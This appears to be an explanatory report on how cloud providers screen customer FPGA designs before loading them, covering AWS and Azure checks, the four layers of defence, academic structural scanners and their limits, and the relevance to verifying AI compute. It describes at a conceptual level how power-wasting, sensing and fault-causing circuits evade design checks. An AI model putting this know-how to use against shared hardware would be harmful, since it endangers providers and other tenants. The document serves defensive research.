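# Screening customer designs on cloud FPGAs, and what it shows about verifying AI workloads

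## Cloud FPGAs and the questions a check can answer

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits can change after manufacture, whereas an ordinary processor has fixed circuits that carry out a programmer's instructions. An FPGA holds a large grid of small logic blocks joined by wires and programmable switches. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (Jin, Gohil and colleagues, 2020) explains that each block contains a lookup table, which can reproduce any logical function of a few inputs, and a flip-flop, which stores one bit. A configuration file determines what each block computes and which blocks connect, so the same chip can compress video with one file loaded and compare genomes with another.

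FPGAs are attractive because they are fast at work that divides into many parallel parts. Jin and colleagues count more than two million logic cells available to customers on the chip Amazon rented out at the time, and all of them can run at once. A designer can also fit the circuit to the problem. If the data are nine-bit numbers, the circuit can be nine bits wide, while a processor would use two bytes for each number.

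Large FPGAs are expensive, and several cloud companies rent them by the hour. Amazon Web Services (AWS) first offered F1 machines and now offers F2, which reached four more regions in November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available* (2025). Microsoft will stop renting FPGAs on May 31, 2027, when its Azure cloud retires the NP-series machines, and it advises customers to move to graphics processors (GPUs).

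### From source code to running circuit

An engineer usually starts by describing what the circuit should do in a hardware description language such as Verilog, or writes in C++ and lets a tool translate it. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020) describes the next steps. Synthesis software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them. Place-and-route then assigns each component to a physical location on a particular model of chip and chooses the wires to connect them. It must ensure that each signal arrives before the next clock tick, or the flip-flop at the destination may store the wrong value. The final stage produces the bitstream, the file of ones and zeros that configures the chip, much as a compiled program is the file that a processor runs.

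An engineer with an FPGA on the desk carries out all of these stages. A cloud customer stops one short and hands over a design checkpoint, the compiled but not yet final form of the design. On AWS the customer uploads the checkpoint to storage and asks for an Amazon FPGA Image, which, as AWS's *create-fpga-image* notes, contains the bitstream. AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* describes the image as compiled, encrypted and signed, and warns that making one can take hours. The customer gets back an identifier, and later loads the design by giving that identifier to a command on the rented machine. Azure works in a similar way. Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)* puts the wait at about half an hour for a small file of 300 megabytes and an hour for one of 1.6 gigabytes. (Microsoft calls the checkpoint file a "netlist", which is loose but common.)

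This division of labour lets the provider inspect every design. Customers cannot load a bitstream they made themselves, so the provider receives each design while its components and connections are still readable. Customers therefore lose some secrecy. Zeitouni and colleagues discuss schemes in which customers encrypt their bitstreams so that the provider cannot read them, but object that the provider then has no guarantee that the contents are harmless.

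AWS divides each F2 chip between its own logic and the customer's. AWS's partition, the shell, manages the system and handles the connection to the host computer. The customer's partition, which AWS calls Custom Logic, has direct access to the card's memory. The current shell leaves 88% of the chip's resources to the customer. Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues (2022) write in *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* that the shell also protects the core system components by keeping them apart from the customer's design. The shell is roughly like an operating system's kernel, which stands between programs and the machine, with the important difference that the shell controls the paths by which data leave the customer's region but has much less control over how much current the customer's circuits draw.

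### Renting in turn and sharing at once

A provider can share one FPGA among many customers by renting the whole chip to each in turn, or by dividing it into regions and running several customers' designs side by side. Zeitouni and colleagues call these temporal and spatial multi-tenancy, but "multi-tenancy" alone now usually means the spatial kind, as it does in the rest of this report. It relies on partial reconfiguration, which lets the operator rewrite one region of the chip while the others keep running. Sharing a chip this way makes commercial sense because a small design would otherwise leave most of it idle.

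Researchers have studied multi-tenancy for years, but customers can hardly buy it anywhere. In 2020, Zeitouni and colleagues found no provider offering it, as far as they could tell from public service descriptions. Two years later, Ahmed and colleagues reported that providers avoided it because of security and privacy concerns. In 2025, Fathy, Nassar and colleagues still described its adoption in cloud systems as "so far missing" in *Timekeepers*, though they pointed to interest from IBM and from a research cluster run with the chipmaker AMD. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) report in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* that AWS gives each FPGA to a single tenant at a time on both F1 and F2.

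So much of the literature on FPGA attacks concerns an arrangement that providers do not sell, and its alarming results should be read with that in mind. Renting each chip to one customer at a time does not eliminate the problem, though, because the provider still owns the chip and another customer will use it next. Zeitouni and colleagues also list attacks that work between successive users of the same chip, and between separate FPGAs that share a power system.

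### Why a circuit is riskier than a program

A program can make a processor work hard, but the manufacturer designed the processor's circuits and knows roughly how much power they can draw. On an FPGA, the customer designs the circuits. According to Jin and colleagues, cloud security usually assumes that an attacker cannot alter the hardware, while FPGA security usually focuses on attackers with physical access to the device. An attacker using a cloud FPGA has no physical access but can still configure its circuits.

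Power is the main concern. A single network of metal and capacitors feeds every region of the chip, including regions that have no logical connection with one another. Zeitouni and colleagues give the standard model of the drop in voltage across it:

V_drop = I·R + L·(dI/dt)

Here I is the current, R the resistance of the network, L its inductance, and dI/dt the rate at which the current changes. The first term grows with steady consumption, and the second with sudden changes in it. Voltage regulators and capacitors can compensate for slow changes, but some swings happen within picoseconds, too fast for either to respond. When the voltage sags, logic slows down, signals arrive late, and flip-flops may store wrong values. The small dips that a circuit causes also depend on the data it is processing, so they can reveal information about that data. Logical isolation between regions doesn't prevent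 any of this, because the regions still share the power supply.

Heat is a second path, because concentrated activity warms and ages the part of the chip where it occurs. The configuration hardware is a third, and Fathy and colleagues warn that tampering with the interface that rewrites regions of a running chip could cause lasting faults.

The literature sorts the resulting harms by what they do to the victim: they take away availability, integrity or confidentiality.

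Loss of availability means shutdown or damage. La, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures*, crashed AWS F1 instances with designs that drew excessive power but had passed the checks then in force. The instances stayed unavailable for between about one hour and more than 200 hours. Physical damage is harder to cause. Dirk, in *How to render cloud FPGAs useless*, a talk at the hacker congress 39C3, reported that several attempts to destroy chips in a laboratory caused no permanent failure, but some wires aged so much in a few days that signals took up to 70% longer to cross them. This is close to damage for a provider, who could not safely rent out such a chip because realistic designs would miss their timing.

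Loss of integrity means that faults make a neighbour's circuit return wrong results while it keeps running, perhaps without any sign of trouble. Fathy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such faults corrupted encryption and made random number generators more predictable. This harm arises only when customers share an FPGA, so its practical importance depends heavily on whether providers ever adopt multi-tenancy.

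Loss of confidentiality means leakage of a neighbour's data. For some years the demonstrations came mostly from laboratory boards. Then *Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?* reported the first recovery of a secret key from an encryption circuit on an F1 instance. AWS rents each F1 chip to one customer, so the experiment is better evidence that the hardware leaks than that customers can currently steal each other's data on it. Images can also leak. Etim and colleagues reconstructed 224-by-224-pixel colour images that a neighbouring circuit was feeding into an image-recognition network. They acknowledge that they ran only the network's first layer, on a small development board under favourable conditions, and that a machine-learning model supplied some of the detail in the reconstructions.

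### Four questions

A provider that examines a design before loading it is trying to prevent these harms. People who talk of "checking" or "verifying" what runs on rented hardware often want something else as well, and it helps to separate four questions:

1. Is the design harmful to the hardware?
2. Is it the design that the customer submitted?
3. Is it what is running now?
4. What is it for?

The design checkpoint is a reasonable place to check whether a design is harmful, because the answer depends on the circuit itself. Whether it is the design the customer submitted is a question of custody, because several pieces of software and at least two organisations handle a design between the engineer's source code and the finished bitstream. Customers have as much reason as providers to ask this second question. Jin and colleagues count malicious cloud providers and malicious design tools, as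 well as malicious neighbours, among the threats to a customer.

Showing which image a chip is running at a given moment requires evidence from the chip. Inspecting the stored files is not enough, because an approved image can sit in storage for months, and a customer with several approved images can swap one for another at will.

A design's purpose is even harder to check, because it may not be in the circuit at all. The same matrix multiplier can serve a weather model or a neural network, depending on the data and how the results are used. A design can be harmless, match the customer's submission exactly and be currently running, yet still serve an undeclared purpose. A provider can also load exactly what the customer sent and find that it disables the machine.

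Many proposed AI rules apply to what chips compute, so enforcing them requires knowing what the chips are used for. One common proposal sets a compute threshold, an amount of computation or a processing speed above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce international AI agreements, explains that someone must then verify that no compute above the threshold is breaking the agreement. For a limit on large training runs, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways to rule out a violation by a set of chips, which are to show that they are incapable of such a run or that they spent a large enough share of their working hours on something else. The second way requires an outsider to know what the chips were doing. These proposals mainly concern specialised AI chips, and rented FPGAs matter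 much less, but FPGA providers already inspect customers' compiled designs before running them.

The word "attestation" makes these questions easy to confuse. In computer security, remote attestation is a procedure in which a device gives a distant party evidence about its own state. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. An Attester produces the evidence, a Verifier appraises it, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. For instance, a bank's computer might refuse to deal with a machine that cannot show it is in a good state. The evidence typically includes signed measurements. A measurement here is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the code or configuration that the device has loaded.

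Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) describes a controller inside Altera chips that sends an outside verifier signed measurements of the configured bitstream, along with certificates of the chip's identity. The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects.

Azure's "FPGA Attestation service" checks a design before any chip loads it. Microsoft takes in a design checkpoint, runs a series of validations on it and, if it passes, returns a bitstream. A pass is evidence about the design but does not show what an FPGA is running. With Altera's mechanism, by contrast, a verifier can use a matching hash to confirm which bitstream the chip has loaded, but the match does not show whether anyone checked that bitstream for harm.

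## What the providers' documents show

A provider can best check a design for harm after the customer uploads a design checkpoint and before the provider releases an image that a chip can load. AWS and Microsoft describe this stage in instructions for engineers, who mostly want to know why a build failed. The instructions explain error messages rather than threats, but readers can infer a good deal from them about what the two companies refuse to load.

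### A submission to AWS F2

Customers build their designs with AWS's development kit. Klix, Hahn and colleagues explain in *Silicon Heist* that the kit contains an encrypted copy of AWS's shell, along with scripts that link the shell to the customer's logic. The checkpoint that customers send back to AWS therefore includes some of AWS's own circuitry, and AWS has to make sure nobody has altered that circuitry.

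The customer packs the checkpoint into an archive with a manifest, a short text file with details such as the clock settings, then uploads the archive and requests an image. AWS issues one identifier for managing the image within a region and another, valid in every region, for loading it. The image is marked "pending" while AWS works on it. AWS describes the checkpoint as encrypted, but the encryption does little to hide the design from AWS. La and colleagues call it obfuscation and conclude that customers have to trust the provider with their designs.

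AWS lists 14 error codes for these requests, and most of them cover routine submission errors, such as a missing manifest, a corrupt archive or an outdated shell version. One code means that the checkpoint does not match its SHA-256 hash. This check catches files that were damaged or altered after the hash was computed. A match is not evidence that the design is safe, because a harmful design also has a valid hash.

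Only one error code clearly concerns the circuit's structure. AWS returns "unsupported design logic" when a design fails validation against the design rules, and gives two examples of possible causes.

The first is a combinational loop, in which logic feeds its output back to its own input with no flip-flop in between. In an ordinary design, signals travel from one flip-flop to the next in step with a clock, but a signal in a loop can keep reversing as fast as the transistors allow. La and colleagues put the speed of such oscillators at a few gigahertz, while most FPGA designs run at a few hundred megahertz. Many fast oscillators together can waste a lot of power, and because their speed varies with the supply voltage, they can also serve as sensors. Engineers sometimes create loops by accident, but AWS still does not generate the image if its tools find one.

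The second is the use of any of 15 built-in blocks. These are specialised circuits that the manufacturer puts on the chip alongside the general-purpose logic. AWS gives them as a plain list, which makes more sense when sorted by function:

| Function | Blocks that AWS refuses | What the blocks offer a design |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | ICAP_TOP, ICAP_BOT, MCAP, FRAME_ECC, STARTUP, USR_ACCESS | Contact with the machinery that loads, checks and starts the chip's configuration |
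| Debugging | MASTER_JTAG, BSCAN1 to BSCAN4 | A connection to JTAG, the standard interface for testing chips |
| Identity | DNA_PORT, EFUSE_USR | Permanent numbers stored in the individual chip |
| Physical state | SYSMON, DCIRESET | Temperature and voltage readings, and control over the calibration of some pins |

AWS says it restricts the blocks "to maintain platform stability and ensure reliable operation of customer workloads". It does not give a reason for each block, but the reasons for restricting those used for configuration, debugging and identity are fairly clear.

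A circuit with access to the configuration machinery might change what the chip does after AWS has approved the design, so the chip could end up running a circuit that AWS never approved.

Engineers use debugging interfaces to inspect and change a chip's internal state. On these chips, the interfaces also give access to permanent security settings. AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* warns that an adversary could take over security features that the owner leaves unused, and then prevent the owner from loading legitimate configurations. Blocking the interfaces takes little away from customers, because AWS offers them a virtual JTAG connection for debugging their own logic.

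A cloud customer normally does not know which physical chip is behind a rented machine, and providers prefer this. Someone who can recognise individual chips can estimate how many the provider owns, learn how it assigns them, and perhaps arrange to rent a chip after a particular customer has used it. La and colleagues recognised individual F1 chips by small physical differences, so the restriction makes identification harder but does not prevent it.

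If the design passes, AWS generates the image, changes its state to "available" and puts a log in the customer's storage. After loading the image, the customer can run another command to see which image the chip holds.

AWS's commands also let an image's owner allow other AWS accounts to load it, or make it public, so the person who runs a design may not be the one who submitted it. The owner can also copy the image to other regions under the same global identifier. Deleting an image or withdrawing permission prevents new loads but doesn't stop copies that are already running. This matters to anyone relying on AWS's check, because AWS checks a design only once, and it may then run for a long time on many machines, used by people the designer doesn't know.

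The submission also includes a name and a description, which come closest to stating the design's purpose. The customer writes both and can change them afterwards. AWS's own examples include "Hello World AFI" and "delete".

### Azure's validation service

Microsoft's validation service accepts files only from accounts that Microsoft has authorised in advance, so screening starts before a customer submits a design. The customer then builds a checkpoint with AMD's tools, puts it in an Azure storage container and grants the service temporary permission to read and write there. The service copies the file, examines it in three parallel phases and writes the results back to the container. Microsoft gives reference times of half an hour for a small file and an hour for one more than five times as large, so part of the wait is probably fixed work that every design goes through.

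If validation fails, the customer receives an error file that identifies the step that failed. If it succeeds, the customer receives logs from each phase and two new files, one containing the bitstream and the other identifying where Microsoft keeps its private copy. AWS gives customers no bitstream, but the difference is small in practice because Microsoft tells customers to use the second file when they program the FPGA. The machine then loads the copy that Microsoft has kept since validation.

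Microsoft also keeps the card's management functions out of the customer's virtual machine. An FPGA card of this type normally appears to its host computer as two devices, one for managing the card and one for using it, and an Azure customer sees only the second. This fits the manufacturer's assumptions. Xilinx's *Security of Alveo Platform* treats a host with access to the management side as trusted, which a provider can hardly say of a paying stranger. (Xilinx made the chips until AMD bought it.)

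Microsoft publishes less than AWS about what the three phases look for, but it does state one specific rule, that a design will be refused if it connects to the card's own network ports. Microsoft gives no reason, but a likely one is that a circuit with its own network connection could bypass the controls that Azure applies to a virtual machine's traffic. Klix and colleagues count raw network traffic among the things that providers keep from FPGA customers. The rule shows that screening can concern the data centre around the chip as well as the chip itself.

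A software upgrade revealed a second ground for rejecting designs. When Microsoft moved the service to the 2021.1 version of the design tools, it warned that Xilinx had added a design rule about the timing of clock signals that might cause some previously acceptable designs to fail. The set of acceptable designs changed because Microsoft installed a new version of Xilinx's tools, not because it announced a new policy. Designs that had already passed under the older tools would keep working, so a pass on Azure means that a design satisfied the rules in force when it was checked.

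Microsoft will retire Azure's FPGA machines in May 2027, which leaves the service little time. It stopped selling one-year and three-year reservations for the machines on April 2, 2026. The service's instructions are still labeled "Preview" and describe a September 2022 tool upgrade as upcoming.

### Other providers, and the end of F1

Chinese providers organise the work in much the same way. Alibaba Cloud accepts only checkpoint files. The design tools produce finished bitstreams by default, so Alibaba tells customers to change the setting before they build. According to Huawei Cloud's *Creating an FPGA Image*, the customer stores a checkpoint and requests an image, then a background service generates the image and returns a log. Huawei offers this in three Chinese regions, and only for the VU9P, the chip that AWS used in F1.

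According to *faascmd常见问题*, Alibaba Cloud's list of common problems with its command-line tool, a customer may hold no more than 30 images and must wait at least half an hour between requests for new ones, even if the previous request failed. The wait may not be intended as a security measure, but it slows down anyone who repeatedly submits variations of a design to find out what the checks will accept.

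The documents are not all recent. Alibaba last updated Alibaba Cloud's *Use faascmd*, its guide to the same tool, in November 2023, and Huawei's user guide for its FPGA servers dates from November 2024. La and colleagues gave an outside account of the checks in 2021, writing that Alibaba, Huawei and the smaller provider Nimbix all used the chipmaker's standard design rules within a security architecture equivalent to Amazon's. They ran their cloud experiments only on AWS, so their expectation that the results would carry over to the other providers is an inference from the shared chip and rules.

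AWS retired F1, the service used in those experiments, on December 20, 2025, after a year of admitting only customers who had used it recently. Much of the published research on commercial cloud FPGAs used F1, so its measurements come from machines that nobody can rent any more. The older work remains relevant because F2 has a newer chip from the same AMD family and, as described above, a similar route from checkpoint to image. But a power limit or a gap in the rules that researchers found on F1 may be different on F2.

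### Four layers of defence

The best-known description of AWS's defences comes from this older work, in which La and colleagues divided them into four layers they called fences. Klix and colleagues still use this scheme for both F1 and F2.

The first layer is inspection of the design. Besides the hash comparison and the search for loops, La and colleagues describe a check that the customer has not altered the shell's part of the checkpoint, and another for unfinished wires, which a malicious design might use to tap into circuitry outside its own region. The chipmaker's design rule checks cover most of the rest. The version of the AMD software that La and colleagues examined had more than 5,000 rules that could stop a build, but only three looked for combinational loops. Design rules exist mainly to help honest engineers produce working circuits, and were only later used for security.

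The provider also has to decide how strictly to apply the rules. The software lets its user change the severity of many rules, so the same fault can stop one build and only produce a warning in another. Two providers running identical software could therefore refuse different designs. At the time of the study, AWS reported violations of timing and power limits but generated the image anyway.

In the second layer, AWS alone generates the bitstream. This rules out hand-edited bitstreams, which can describe electrical faults, such as short circuits, that the normal tools would never produce. La and colleagues could not get past this layer, so they never put a short circuit on an AWS chip.

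The third layer is AWS's control over loading. Customers can program the chip only through AWS's commands and have no direct access to the image or the chip's configuration port. La and colleagues found no way around this layer either.

The fourth is runtime monitoring. On F1, the system issued warnings when power use was too high, stopped the customer's clocks at around 100 watts, and shut the chip down if it reached 125°C. La and colleagues regard monitoring as a secondary protection because a circuit can increase its current draw faster than any monitor can respond.

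AWS relies on the first of the four layers, the inspection, to stop a harmful design before it runs. La and colleagues point out that any design that passes the inspection will also pass the second and third layers, which only make sure that the bitstream on the chip comes from the checkpoint that AWS inspected. The fourth layer, monitoring, is a backstop once the circuit is already running.

### The 2025 disclosure

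In April 2025, Klix and colleagues told AWS and AMD about a gap in the design checks on F1 and F2. AWS confirmed the problem and added mitigations before the researchers published. AMD notified other customers that run similar chips in their clouds and issued a design advisory on "Preventing Unauthorized Access to FPGA Resources".

AWS's list of 15 refused blocks follows that advisory, as AWS notes. The list seems to extend the earlier practice considerably. In their account of the inspection in 2021, La and colleagues mention a dedicated check for only one of the 15, the block that reveals the chip's identity number.

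The response was quick by the standards of hardware security, partly because the weakness was in the rules. A provider cannot easily replace thousands of chips, but it can refuse designs that use particular parts of them. A rule applied at submission covers every new design at once, which is an advantage of having customers hand over checkpoints.

AWS said little publicly about the change. Its *F2 Developer Kit Release Notes* contain one line that probably refers to it, under version 2.2.1: "Updated error codes in create-fpga-image for unsupported design logic". The entry is undated, but it falls between the releases that added support for AMD's 2025.1 and 2025.2 tools. It is listed with a fix for reading source files and an update to a networking example, and would have given customers no reason to think that AWS had just closed a security hole.

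### What the documents leave open

Providers may run checks that they do not publish. AWS gives its two grounds for refusal only as examples, so there may be others, and Microsoft describes three phases without saying what each one does. Providers have good reason to withhold these details, because an attacker could use a complete list of rules to work out what they miss. But without the details, an outsider cannot tell a strict provider from a lax one. For example, AWS might scan for power-wasting circuits with a tool like those academic groups have built, but its published error codes would look the same whether or not it did.

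The opposite mistake is to treat a description of a check as evidence that the check works. Before April 2025, a careful reader of AWS's instructions would have learned that AWS validated every design and generated every bitstream itself. Both statements were true, but the check still had a gap, and finding it took people with an account, a design and some persistence.

Neither company's instructions say how often its screening passes a harmful design or how often it refuses a harmless one, and both rates are needed to judge how well the screening works. A provider could estimate the second rate fairly easily, because customers with legitimate designs complain when a build fails. The first is much harder to estimate, because a harmful design that gets through produces the same "available" message as any other, and the provider learns of its mistake only if the circuit later does something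 noticeable, such as crashing a machine. A circuit that quietly measures voltage may never be noticed.

Microsoft says that designs approved under older tools continue to work. AWS has an "unavailable" state for images that F2 machines can no longer use, so it has some way to withdraw them, but its command reference does not explain when it does so or whether it re-examines previously approved images when it adds a rule. After a change like the one in 2025, re-examination could matter more than the rule itself, because an attacker who already had an approved image would not need to submit another.

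The providers also do not state in their instructions how many designs they refuse. Even if AWS published its number, it would be hard to interpret, because AWS returns the same error code to a student who wired a loop by accident, an engineer who reused an old debugging circuit and someone who wanted to bring down the machine. To separate attacks from mistakes, AWS would have to investigate why each customer built the circuit that way, and the checkpoint does not contain that information.

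## Scanners that search for forbidden structures

Academic groups have also built scanners for FPGA designs, and they publish much of what the providers keep private, including which designs they tested and what their tools miss. The earliest of these scanners search a design's structure. They check the submitted circuit against a list of suspicious arrangements of components, and refuse or flag the design if they find one. The check is static, meaning that the circuit is never run. Researchers often call this kind of scanner an antivirus for FPGAs, and it shares antivirus software's weaknesses as well as its purpose.

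### From bitstream back to netlist

The search needs a netlist, but a bitstream is one long string of unlabeled settings. La and colleagues note that the two correspond one to one, so software that knows which bit controls which part of the chip can undo the last step of the design process. It reads the contents of every lookup table and the position of every programmable switch, then writes out the components and connections they produce. Manufacturers rarely publish the format, so researchers have had to work it out one chip family at a time. The engineer's names are lost, though software can search the netlist just as well without them. Krautter (2022), in *Analysis and Mitigation of Remote Side-Channel and Fault Attacks*, describes a recovered netlist whose wires have only numbers, which makes it very hard for a person to understand.

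*MaliGNNoma* (2024) points out that a cloud provider may not need to recover the customer's netlist, because it already has it. In 2021 La and colleagues gave their scanner a second input that reads design checkpoints directly. Recovery also takes time and often works for only one manufacturer's chips, so *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) rejects it for checks that must run just before a chip loads a design.

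The best reason to scan the bitstream anyway is that the scan would also catch a harmful circuit that somebody inserted while the bitstream was being generated, or afterwards. Mätas, La and colleagues (2020) prefer bitstream scanning for this reason in *Powerhammering through Glitch Amplification*. This advantage matters little to a provider that generates every bitstream itself and trusts its own software. A provider that let customers upload finished bitstreams would have no choice but to scan them.

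Researchers disagree about how well bitstream scanning protects the customer's secrets. La and colleagues think it protects a design better than netlist scanning does, while Zeitouni and colleagues object that the scanner still needs the unencrypted bitstream. Both points are fair, because a netlist recovered from the bitstream, with its numbered wires, is harder to copy from than the customer's own checkpoint but still contains the whole circuit.

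### Searching the graph for loops

The scanner treats the netlist as a directed graph, in which each component is a node and each connection is an arrow from the sender of a signal to its receiver. A combinational loop is then a path that returns to its starting point without passing through a flip-flop. Ordinary designs contain many loops that do pass through a flip-flop (any counter has one), so the scanner ignores the flip-flops and searches the rest of the graph for loops.

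Scanners find loops by looking for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where every node can be reached from every other. If A feeds B, B feeds C and C feeds A, the three form a group. Any group of more than one node contains a loop, and so does a single node with an arrow to itself. A scanner could instead start at each component in turn and follow every wire to see whether it leads back, but on a chip with over a million lookup tables this would repeat an enormous amount of work.

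Tarjan's algorithm, which La and colleagues use, finds all the groups in one pass. It follows arrows as deep as they go and numbers the nodes in the order it reaches them. For each node, it also records the lowest-numbered node that the node can get back to, ignoring nodes already assigned to a group. If a node can't get back to an earlier unassigned node, it and any unassigned nodes reached after it form a complete group. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows, so doubling the size of a design roughly doubles the search time.

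This makes loops an unusually good target for a scanner. The search needs no threshold or guesswork, and it finds any loop in the graph. However, it misses loops that the graph leaves out. La and colleagues found that the manufacturer's design rules missed loops through some kinds of component, and they extended their own search to cover them. A loop is also not necessarily harmful. Some loops settle into a steady state instead of oscillating, and a few oscillators on a large chip use very little power.

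### The first scanners

The approach goes back to 2018, when Gnad, Rapp and colleagues presented what they called a first attempt at an FPGA antivirus in *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs*. They chose Lattice's iCE40 chips because hobbyists and researchers had already decoded the bitstream format. These chips are small, and the one on their test board has fewer than 8,000 lookup tables.

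They tried to list the properties that an attack would need, rather than store copies of known attacks, and arrived at three signatures. The first, for circuits that cause faults or crashes, is more loops than a set limit, together with a shared signal that could control them. The second, for voltage sensors, is a loop whose output the rest of the design can read, and a single such loop is enough to raise suspicion. The third is for sensors without loops, which depend on signals that arrive too late for the clock, so the scanner runs a timing analysis and reports every path that is too slow.

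Gnad and colleagues tested two of the three signatures on a design they had built, which contained both a crashing circuit and a voltage sensor. The scanner isolated the loops and the register that controlled them, and the timing analysis found the same slowest path in the recovered netlist as in the original. The checks took about two minutes in total. This showed that the method works on attacks its inventors had built, but they did not test a set of harmless designs, so the results can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate.

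They still expected false alarms, because many designs have parts that run on different clocks. Where a signal crosses between these parts, the engineer adds a circuit to handle the crossing safely and tells the timing software to ignore that path. The bitstream doesn't include that instruction. A customer therefore can't fool a scanner that works from the bitstream by marking a sensor as a path to ignore, but the scanner also has no record of legitimate exceptions, so it reports harmless crossings as faults.

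Krautter, a co-author of the 2018 work, later helped extend the scanner and tested it on harmless circuits from two standard benchmark collections and two open processor designs. It flagged none of them. This is encouraging for conventional designs, which make up most of the benchmark collections, but it is weaker evidence that the scanner would pass designs from customers with a real use for loops or unusual timing.

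### FPGADefender

The Lattice chips were convenient for research, but cloud providers don't rent them out. La, Mätas and colleagues (2020), in *FPGADefender*, brought structural scanning to Xilinx's UltraScale+ family, which includes the chips in AWS's F1 machines, and concentrated on circuits that oscillate by themselves. The tool grew quickly. By 2021 it ran the following checks:

| Check | What it searches for | Why |
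|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | Combinational loops through any kind of component | They can waste power or sense voltage |
| Fan-out | One signal that drives an unusually large number of components | It may control a power-wasting circuit |
| Forbidden ports | Connections to parts of the chip that the provider reserves | They could interfere with the shell |
| Forbidden paths | Use of particular wires | Data can leak between wires that run side by side |
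| Short circuits | Invalid switch settings | They can damage the chip |
| Glitches | Logic that may switch many times in one clock cycle | It can waste power without any loop |

The short-circuit check applies only to finished bitstreams. Each check returns a score, and the provider decides how high a score it will tolerate.

Mätas and colleagues added the glitch check, and their test of it gives the clearest measure of how much harmful and harmless designs differ. A glitch is a brief false output that occurs when the inputs of a logic block change at slightly different moments. All circuits have some glitches, and each one uses power. The manufacturer's power estimate did little to reveal designs that exploit glitches. Across a series of test circuits on a small UltraScale+ board, the estimate rose by less than 0.01 watts, while the board's actual power draw rose from 4.0 to 12.2 watts.

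The check estimates how often each wire could switch and adds up the estimates for the whole design. It assumes the worst case, in which every flip-flop changes on every clock tick and glitches never cancel out. The harmful design scored about 10.4 million. Of 17 ordinary designs, 16 scored below 600,000, including two processors and a cryptocurrency miner. The other, a circuit for the hash function SHA3, scored 4.1 million because it mixes bits heavily and has few registers to stop glitches from spreading.

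A threshold between 4.1 and 10.4 million would have sorted these designs perfectly, but it wouldn't be safe to rely on. The SHA3 circuit used only 15% of the chip's lookup tables, leaving room for more copies. Because the score is a sum, a customer running three copies side by side, a natural thing to do on an FPGA, would score around 12 million, more than the attack. The provider could raise the threshold and miss some attacks, or keep it and reject some customers who compute hashes.

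Speed was a separate obstacle. The original scanner, written in Python, could take more than a day on the large designs that cloud customers typically run. La and colleagues rewrote it in C++ and tested both versions on three designs for the F1 chip. The scan time fell from 15 minutes to 40 seconds for a nearly empty chip, and from over two and a half hours to 44 seconds for a design that filled about a third of it. For a design that filled the chip, the new scanner took 90 seconds, while the old one had still not finished when they stopped it after 30 hours. Cloud customers already wait far longer than 90 seconds for an image, so they would hardly notice the scan.

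The same paper offers providers a simpler option, a single script that adds custom rules to the manufacturer's software and combines them with timing analysis. The script detects every oscillator that the team had tested on AWS. The team already knew those circuits when it wrote the script, so this result shows only that the script closes the known gaps.

There is some evidence that the industry took notice. The University of Manchester submitted *FPGADefender* (2020) to Britain's national assessment of university research, and reported that Xilinx had supported further work with $60,000 in cash and $20,000 in equipment, and that AWS had adopted patches based on the method in summer 2020. Universities write these submissions to impress assessors, and Manchester also called the work the first solution of its kind, overlooking the Lattice scanner of 2018. But the claim about AWS is specific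 and fits the account by La and colleagues, who had contacted the company and tested on its machines with permission. Adopting patches is also a smaller step than running the whole scanner.

### What honest customers lose

Some legitimate designs need the free-running oscillators that scanners reject. Electronic noise makes an oscillator's timing vary slightly, and engineers use that variation to generate random numbers for encryption keys. Small manufacturing differences also make the same oscillator run at a slightly different speed on every chip, so a set of oscillators can serve as a chip's fingerprint, called a physical unclonable function. A device can derive a secret key from this fingerprint without storing the key.

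La and colleagues recognised individual F1 chips by fingerprints of this kind. A customer who wants a device-specific key may submit much the same circuit as one who wants to map AWS's fleet, so a structural scanner has to accept or reject both. A ban on loops is probably a small loss for most customers, because the host computer can supply random numbers. It matters more to anyone who sells random number generators or studies how these chips age.

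Timing rules also block some legitimate designs. A few customers run their circuits faster than the timing analysis allows and accept an occasional wrong result. La and colleagues cite a neural-network design that ran up to 40% faster this way without much loss of accuracy. The same technique can turn an ordinary adder into a voltage sensor, so they think the provider has to choose between security and what these users want.

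### Harmful designs made of ordinary parts

A list of signatures covers only the harmful designs its authors thought of. Zeitouni and colleagues point out that someone has to keep updating it as new ones appear, as antivirus companies do. Krautter accepts that this applies to the Lattice scanner, which some attacks described in the same thesis may evade. La and colleagues were more hopeful. They argued that because an FPGA has only a few types of component, there can only be a few basic ways to misuse them, and a well-maintained scanner might eventually cover them all. Mätas and colleagues already considered FPGADefender, with the glitch check in place, a "mostly complete solution" to power-wasting circuits.

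Later work found weaknesses in this approach. Nassar, Krautter and colleagues, in *Meta-Scanner*, describe harmful designs built from ordinary modules, such as encryption circuits, that earlier checkers fail to detect. Restricting designs to a limited set of components doesn't help much here, because no single component or connection is unusual and the harm comes from how much of the circuit switches at once. Whether any examination of structure could determine that is discussed below. Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier, in *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, likewise see the attacker's ability to come up with new designs as the basic limit on this kind of checking.

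On Nassar and colleagues' collection of 475 designs, the existing checkers reached an accuracy of at most 84.0%. Because 38% of the designs were malicious, a checker that labeled every design harmless would have been right 62% of the time. However, they assembled the collection partly to include attacks that the older tools miss, and nobody knows how often such designs appear among real submissions.

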